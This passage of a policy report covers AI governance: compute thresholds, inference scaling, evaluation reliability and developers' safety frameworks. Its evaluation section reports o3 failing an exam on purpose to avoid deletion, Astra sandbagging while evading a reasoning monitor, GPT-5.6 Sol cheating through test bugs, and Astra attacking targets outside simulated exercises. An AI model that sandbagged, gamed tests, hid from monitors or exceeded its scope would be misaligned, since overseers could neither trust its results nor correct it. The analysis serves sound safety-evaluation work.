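The EU may struggle to examine so many models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The median forecast would give each person four to five models, many of them well behind the most capable ones. The regulator could end up checking paperwork for every model instead of testing a few properly.

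Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews matter more than the new number because, if the largest training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in only about a year and a half.

### Alternatives and their costs

A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 new models a year would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This is close to the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues think regulators should focus on.

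If the threshold rises with the largest training run, models can leave the regulated group without becoming any safer. If the largest run reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁵ and no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B. This is acceptable if the aim is to detect new dangers, but not if older models still need safeguards. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' training runs, which many companies keep secret. A regulator could solve this problem by publishing an updated figure every six months.

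California's revenue test reduces the burden on small companies more directly and makes it easier to impose duties on the developer as a whole, including for models it uses only internally. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it has sold much. A test based on training cost avoids this problem, but as chips improve, a fixed dollar threshold exempts training runs that use more computation. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a $70 million training run would cost about $35 million two years later.

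Another possibility is to count users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a plan in which companies would report usage figures and models that reach millions of people could face extra oversight. This would suit persuasion, where the harm depends heavily on how many people a model reaches, but it would work badly for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm. Usage figures are also available only after a model is released.

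Some researchers would adjust compute to account for better algorithms. If new methods make training four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an "effective compute" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP compared with the old methods. However, there is no agreed way to measure effective compute, and an outside check could require access to a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler think the measure is more useful inside companies than in law.

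Of these measures, capability tests assess the danger most directly. But they are expensive, their results depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer can manipulate them by choosing easy tests. They are clearly better than compute as a second stage of screening, but using them as the first stage would require regulators to test models to decide which ones to test.

Some versions of California's SB 1047 combined the two approaches by covering models above a compute threshold as well as smaller ones with similar abilities. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but defends it because AI changes so quickly. The combined test would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold alone would miss, but a small developer might have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it. The EU avoids most of that cost by having the Commission designate smaller models, though this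 works only if its staff notice them in time.

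## How do frameworks handle capability added while a model runs?

Users can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, running it many times or connecting it to better tools. These methods don't add to the training compute that legal thresholds are based on, and a developer's tests cover them only if the testers used the same methods.

### How a finished model becomes more capable

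A model asked to find a security flaw in a large program may do better if it can write out several pages of reasoning before it answers. If it fails, the user can restart it. The user can also build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools such as a debugger, returns the results and prompts it to continue. A more elaborate scaffold can divide the program among several copies of the model. To supply knowledge missing from the model's training, the user can add the program's manual and old bug reports to its context, the text it can take into account at one time.

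Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". Inference gains come from spending more computation while the model runs, whether on longer reasoning or on more attempts. Systems gains come from what people build around the model, such as tools, scaffolds, carefully prepared context and teams of agents, and from fine-tuning for a narrow use. (A further category, asset gains, requires something most people cannot get, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws.)

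Users pay for extra inference each time they use it, whereas a published scaffold costs almost nothing to copy. Gains from inference are also easier to forecast because they often follow a smooth curve, while a new scaffold can work much better than anything the developer tried. In 2024, Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to discover a zero-day vulnerability. In practice, gains from scaffolds and inference combine. Astra had up to 64 assistants and 29 hours when it broke into a browser, so the result reflects the setup as well as the model.

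### One success in fifty attempts

A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a dangerous task has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, even though the 2% rate may make it look harmless.

This holds only if the attempts are independent. A 2% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest, so repetition would add nothing. Real results tend to fall between these extremes. On ten long attack exercises that Irregular ran for OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% but solved six exercises at least once. Astra averaged 59% and solved nine at least once.

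The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. Someone attacking a server finds out at once whether the code worked, but someone with 50 proposed laboratory protocols would have to try them by hand. Generating more protocols on a computer would not reduce that work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this feedback in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, repeated attempts raised models' scores by 25 percentage points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not.

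Repetition also weakens safeguards, so in one of its jailbreak tests OpenAI reports how often a model gets through a given number of attacks without giving a single unsafe answer.

### One run beside a training threshold

At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that uses 10 million tokens on a task needs about:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

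This is one five-millionth of the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and fifty such runs would use only a hundred-thousandth of it. A regulator who added inference compute to the training total could therefore still miss the run that caused harm.

### How much the token budget changes a test result

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on each task, partly to save money. Until late 2025, this had little effect on cyber test results because most models got stuck early. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and Irregular found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

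The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If a developer had set an indicative threshold of 25%, the model would be far below it with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million. If the pattern continued, the success rate would reach about 41% at 200 million tokens.

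The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the smaller budget had understated both the models' ability and their rate of progress.

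Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI has still kept a limit of 2.5 million for some comparisons, because the models otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons.

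McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, checked whether the effect extends beyond cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five public tests.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
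| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Models gained little on the two software-related tests, partly because the usual budgets were already large. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On AISI's short cyber tasks, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million.

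AISI thinks extra inference compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. This would make it more important for cyber risks than for laboratory biology, where often only an experiment can confirm an answer. But none of these tests measures help with pathogens, so the comparison is still a guess.

Each extra token also helps less than the one before. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) shows this in two small open models, tested mainly on competition mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.8% with a budget of 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The gain per token fell by more than half, but the gain per doubling fell only from 8.7 points to 7.3. An attacker who keeps doubling the budget will eventually run out of money or reach a plateau, but the model may have crossed a dangerous threshold by then.

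### What the frameworks require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with inference most directly. Its signatories recognise that a risk assessment should consider the computing resources that will foreseeably be available when the model runs. They must also carry out lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that they define and justify. The Code lists inference compute among the possible triggers, along with time, training compute and changes in who has access. A developer could commit to retesting whenever it raised the maximum inference compute per task tenfold. A worrying result from a lighter test can lead to a full reassessment.

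In full evaluations, the Code requires developers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, including at inference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists test-time compute among the things developers can adapt to meet this requirement. The Code does not set a number of tokens. A developer worried about state-backed hackers would need to use a very large number, while one that expected only amateurs could justify using fewer, so the choice of attacker partly determines the score.

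Company policies tie retesting mainly to changes in the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes a rule then in Anthropic's policy that required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute measures training, so a user who gave a finished model 100 times as many tokens would not have triggered the first condition. The six-month condition could have caught any resulting gains in capability, but perhaps months late. Anthropic's current policy calls for regular Risk Reports, and Google reassesses a model after substantial changes.

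It is unclear whether a new inference setting counts as a substantial change. In 2025, OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for GPT-5's "pro" setting, which ran the same model with parallel computation, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting strong proxies. Skipping the repeat tests may have been reasonable for GPT-5, but it would be harder to defend for a model whose scores on dangerous tasks were still rising when testing stopped.

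In Astra's system card, OpenAI calls its capability results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that longer rollouts (complete runs of the model on a task), more prompting or fine-tuning, or different scaffolds could bring out more capability than its testers saw. For ExploitGym, it reports success at different token counts, so readers can see whether the model was still improving at the token limit.

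A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it has stayed below one. The warning therefore weakens OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology, since that conclusion depends on four scores that a better setup might raise. It does not affect the conclusion that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity.

### Can inference make up for training?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described how extra inference creates a problem for training thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). As a rule of thumb, Ord treats each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference, which is four tenfold increases, the gain is worth 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute. The model would perform roughly like one trained with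 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, well above both the European and the Californian thresholds.

Ord's February 2025 essay warned that scaling inference could break the whole strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. In the revised version that GovAI published in October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he still expects inference to complicate the thresholds but does not think regulators should necessarily abandon them. Models with the most training compute can use extra inference too, so they will probably remain the most capable, and current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of inference can exceed.

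A later study, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), supports the more moderate version. It compared public test results from models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

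Either figure is compatible with Ord's rule of thumb, which implies a factor of about 27. The disagreement is over how far inference can replace training. At these rates, a model would need about 3,000 to 20,000 times as much inference to make up for a thousandfold difference in training. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns and a plateau among models from every period, so such a large substitution is unlikely on the study's tests. Models with more training also scored higher at any given token budget.

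These findings come from sparse data, mostly on science and mathematics, and the training compute of many closed models is only estimated. The study also leaves out repeated sampling, the method that would suit an attacker who can easily check the results. It was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed international agreement relies on training thresholds.

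Smaller substitutions of run-time computation for training already happen. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that equalled some larger reasoning models by using a new inference method. A fixed training threshold can therefore identify most of the strongest models but still miss some that are capable enough to be dangerous.

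Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained specifically to use heavy inference. This would cover DeepSeek-R1. But developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the lower threshold could end up applying to nearly everyone and cover many harmless models. The EU's small evaluation unit would struggle with the extra work. Using the Commission's existing power to designate individual models makes more sense, provided someone has tested them with a large inference budget. Ord points out that SB 53 gives California no equivalent power.

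### Declared budgets and tests at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes regulating the inference setting. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can select for each call to the model, then run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. An auditor could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and detailed logs. For high-risk uses, developers would also keep full records of the model's reasoning, although those records may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

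A limit on each call does not limit the total, because an agent can make hundreds of calls during one task and a user can restart the task 50 times. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make the problem worse, but overstates the scale by suggesting that inference for a single task can use far more compute than training the model. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to process more than 17 trillion tokens to use as much compute as DeepSeek-R1's training. A better declaration would cover the total per task and per customer, though a customer could still open several accounts.

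Testing at several compute budgets is a stronger proposal because it works even if nobody enforces a limit. A developer would publish a curve instead of a single score, so readers could see whether more compute was still improving the results. AISI already tests frontier models this way and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Its 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, which any frontier developer could afford. Longer tasks cost much more, so AISI is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

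The curve still needs an end point. Goemans and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A developer could, for instance, test what an attacker could do with $10,000 and one month. This question is easier to answer than what the model could do with unlimited inference, and it connects the test to the attackers in the risk model.

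### Oversight after release

Even a generous test cannot include scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to watch public leaderboards, code repositories and research papers for new techniques, and to reassess released models when they appear. They would also give some responsibility to companies that build much more capable systems on top of other firms' models. They accept that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve, and that the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that better scaffolds and more inference let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level stays the same.

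Cloud providers could look for dangerous use as it happens by verifying their customers' identities, scanning a targeted part of their activity for signs of misuse, or looking for unusual patterns of computation. The run in the example above would be hard to detect from its pattern of computation. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed could perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in about an hour and a half, and a real run would probably take longer but still look like ordinary business. A legitimate security firm searching for flaws would also produce much the same pattern as a criminal group.

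Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising in combination, for example when a filter flags dangerous content from a customer whose computing use is surging without a verified reason. They admit that privacy law, confidential workloads and coordination between providers may make such monitoring impractical. It would also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

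### Does the cost of inference limit the danger?

Heavy inference is expensive, which limits how widely people can use it. Ord calculates that if a developer reaches a given ability level by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. Someone who stole the model would still have to pay for each use. These limits offer protection against harms that depend on scale. A million persuasive conversations at $0.05 each cost $50,000, but at 100 times the price they would cost $5 million.

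It protects much less against an attack that has to succeed only once. At AISI's average of $10 per run, 50 attempts would cost about $500. Ord makes the same exception for people who need high performance on a few tasks, such as learning how to get access to chemical or biological weapons. For them, extra inference makes more models good enough.

The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests is also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that it falls by a median of 73-fold a year, or by 27-fold in a weighted estimate that leaves out one outlying series. At those rates, a run that costs $10,000 today would cost about $140 to $370 in a year. High costs may give defenders some time to prepare, but developers should not count on them as a lasting safeguard.

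A developer may also be able to use heavy inference to produce good answers, train a new model to give similar answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final version was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 without searching, which is about the level of the best human players. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the method will work as well for language models. If it does, abilities that once required an expensive run would become available at the ordinary price, and a developer would have to test the new model from the start.

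## How far can an evaluation result be trusted?

Even with a generous inference budget, a test score can be too high or too low. The test may have too few questions, and the model may refuse to answer, reproduce answers from its training data or detect that it is being tested. These errors matter most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Small samples

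On ProtocolQA, the test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold was 54%, so this looks like a clear miss. But the test has only 108 questions, and another 108 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The usual margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

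Astra's margin of error is about 9 points, so the interval runs from roughly 36% to 55% and includes the threshold. If refusals count as wrong, the score is 41.4% and the whole interval, about 32% to 51%, is below the threshold. Running the same questions again would average out random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

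The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 procedures, and a model that understands a procedure may get all three right. If the questions are independent, Astra's score of 48.4% has an interval of about 41% to 56%. In the extreme case where Astra gets all three or none right for each procedure, the interval widens to about 35% to 62%, which includes the 36.4% threshold.

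The thresholds are uncertain too, because OpenAI based them on small groups of 12 to 36 experts. For ProtocolQA, it used the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores. The 95% confidence interval for the 80th percentile of all such scientists runs from the group's eighth-best score to its best. With 12 experts, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them score below the true 80th percentile.

Small changes to the test software can also affect results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an update to the company's version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but if a threshold had been set between 0.56 and 0.59, only Opus 5 would have exceeded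 it under the old version and only Mythos 5 under the new one.

### Refusals

A refusal gives almost no evidence about what a model knows, whereas a wrong answer suggests that it lacks some knowledge. Evaluators can report a range of scores, from the lowest, with every refusal counted as wrong, to the highest, with every refusal counted as correct. Better prompts or tools could still raise the model's score above this range by improving its results on the questions it did answer.

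On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, Astra passes the 80% threshold under one of the two methods and falls short under the other. It would have passed if it had known the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. Guessing among the four options would have given it about four correct answers. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong if it mostly refuses the hardest or most dangerous ones.

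The upper bound is also a poor measure of progress. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. A developer that looked only at adjusted scores could mistake a more cautious model for a more capable one.

When refusals are common, it is better to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no refusal training. This matters especially for long tasks, where one refusal can end the attempt, and for trials with people, who may give up or change their plans after a refusal. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons because refusals would have lowered the results.

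Removing refusal training does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It also suspects that this version was worse than the final model at some of the work, such as making realistic plans, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment. On OpenAI's SHP2 protein test, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. OpenAI tested both and used the higher score, which is a sensible precaution.

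### Saturation, contamination and leaks

A saturated test can show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not how far past it the model is or whether the next model is more dangerous. Two of OpenAI's four tests for the High biology threshold may be saturated. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its harmful manipulation thresholds, which are separate from those in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

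When models score too high on a test for it to be informative, developers often rely on judgement instead. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, along with measures of how fast the company's research was progressing. This evidence relates more directly to the real danger than a benchmark does, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

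Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. It occurs when the training data contain the test's answers or something close to them. This may have happened with the published browser flaws in ExploitBench. OpenAI tried to prevent it in the SHP2 test by using unpublished measurements. It also kept the best-studied variants of the protein out of the set Astra had to predict, since a model could have learned about those from scientific papers.

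A model can also find clues to the answer in the test itself. OpenAI's retired protein-binding test was meant to hide how many of the five proteins were correct, but some interim model versions inferred that there was only one from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". That information raises the chance of a correct guess from about 3%, for a random choice among all 31 possible combinations, to 20%. OpenAI found the leak only by reading records of what the models had done.

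Some models look for shortcuts in tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test to learn about hidden checks and, in one task, extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating.

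| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the general trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when the aim is to measure ordinary software skill. For cyber risk, though, the ability to break into the test software is part of the danger, and counting it as failure leaves that ability out of the score.

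An automatic grader can score answers wrongly even when the model doesn't cheat. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' checks because the grader may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. To measure it, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

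This ability is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The results also depended on which model produced the real-use records, since all the models tended to rate Claude's records as more natural than those of GPT or Gemini.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models sometimes remarked that they were being tested, but this had little effect on their behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

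In at least one case, however, the effect was large. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry exam and came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then failed the exam on purpose, although nobody had told it to protect itself. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is known as sandbagging.

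Testers often look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers it deliberately got wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same instructions, the monitor caught it nearly every time. The test shows only what Astra can do when told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

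That limits what a clean audit can show. Anthropic checked 500 records from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on biology tests and 300 from Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests, and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. If the audit could recognise every case, finding none in 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. If it could recognise only 11% of cases, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. (The 11% comes from OpenAI's monitor and model, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

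Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic looks for such cases with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one long simulated conversation with a distressed user, an early version of Mythos 5.1 behaved well, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise even though nobody had mentioned grading.

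Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

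Evaluations can also overstate a model's tendency to misbehave. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* reports that Gemini tends to play along when it recognises a scenario as fictional, which can include acting as a misaligned AI. AISI faced a similar uncertainty with Astra, which attacked targets outside simulated cyber exercises in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

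A low score on a capability test therefore no longer shows inability unless the developer also has evidence that the model tried. Astra scored 0% on the protein-binding test, while its predecessor scored 7.6%. Nothing suggests that Astra was holding back, and the test had other flaws, but the score alone cannot show whether a model lacks an ability or chooses not to show it.

### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

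A developer needs only one well-checked success to show that a model has a dangerous ability. After Astra broke into a widely used browser, failures on other tests could not show that it was unable to do so. High benchmark scores are weaker evidence because contamination or a leak may explain them, but testers can often resolve that doubt by checking whether an exploit works.

To show that a model lacks an ability, the developer has to justify five assumptions. The tests must cover every important route to the harm, the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability, the model must have tried to do well, the score must be below the threshold by more than the margin of error, and the threshold must be set at the right level. If the developer is 90% sure of each assumption and they are independent, it can be only about 59% sure that all five hold.

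This explains why developers add safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. Suppose leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 100 times worse than protecting a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%, and few developers could claim from tests like these to be 99% sure that a model is harmless. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applies the matching protections.

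Safeguards for higher thresholds restrict more legitimate work, which makes them harder to apply as a precaution, so developers still try to show that a model hasn't reached those thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Its main evidence was that experts who worked with the model found its ideas unoriginal and its plans too optimistic. Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology, which reduces the harm if its conclusion is wrong.

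*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees with the determination's conclusion but criticises the support for it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero out of four. The review also estimates that in one design task, the comparison group had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which could have made the model look weaker than it was.

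METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support it. A poorly supported conclusion can still be true, but a developer that relies on it is taking a larger risk than its report suggests.

### Making results more reliable

Fresh, private tests, such as OpenAI's newest browser and biology tasks, are the best defence against contamination. But outsiders cannot inspect a private test for leaks or bad questions, and the test becomes less private each time a developer shares it. One solution is for an independent body to keep the questions and use each set only a few times.

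Outside testers can catch mistakes that a developer has missed or has reason to overlook, but only if they have enough time and access. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol required OpenAI to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. O'Brien recommends giving evaluators secure access to a model's internal activity and to information about its training, to help them investigate whether a low score reflects a lack of ability.

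Uplift trials avoid the assumption that good test answers translate into useful help, but they have sampling problems. They need many participants who are willing to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, and METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Biological trials could face a similar problem as AI becomes part of ordinary study and laboratory work.

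The easiest improvement is to report the uncertainty. A developer could publish the interval around each score and each expert threshold, give results with refusals counted both ways, and decide before testing what it will do if the interval includes the threshold. Raman and colleagues' rule for uplift studies is to run a larger study in that case, and the same rule would suit question sets. If Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA had stayed the same, about 130 questions instead of 108 would have been enough to put the 54% threshold outside the interval. OpenAI would also need more than 19 scientists to be confident that 54% was the right threshold.

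## Which gaps remain between indicators and decisions?

More questions and larger expert groups would make a test score more reliable, but they wouldn't determine how much risk a developer should accept. Campos and colleagues want developers to set that level first and derive their test thresholds from it, but companies have mostly started with the tests.

### The missing risk tolerance

Working for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every company on each one. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

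| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could triple its overall score by copying practices that other companies already use. Copying would help least with risk analysis, which covers tolerances and indicators, because no company does it well. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

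SaferAI also designed the method used as the standard, so a low score partly reflects a company's choice of a different approach. The graders assessed written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions of Anthropic's and Google's policies. But the finding on tolerances depends little on the graders' judgement, since a stated maximum probability is easy to spot.

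Because of this omission, two companies could publish the same policy against "severe" harm while accepting very different levels of risk. One might accept a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is ten expected deaths a year. The other might accept a 0.01% chance, which is one expected death every ten years.

Anthropic (2026) gives the fullest explanation of why companies find firm thresholds difficult. The company found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that can't tell whether a model has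 a described ability is even less able to estimate the probability of harm.

GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A numerical tolerance would similarly tempt companies to understate their risk estimates, and under California's SB 53 a published figure could become a promise that the state can enforce.

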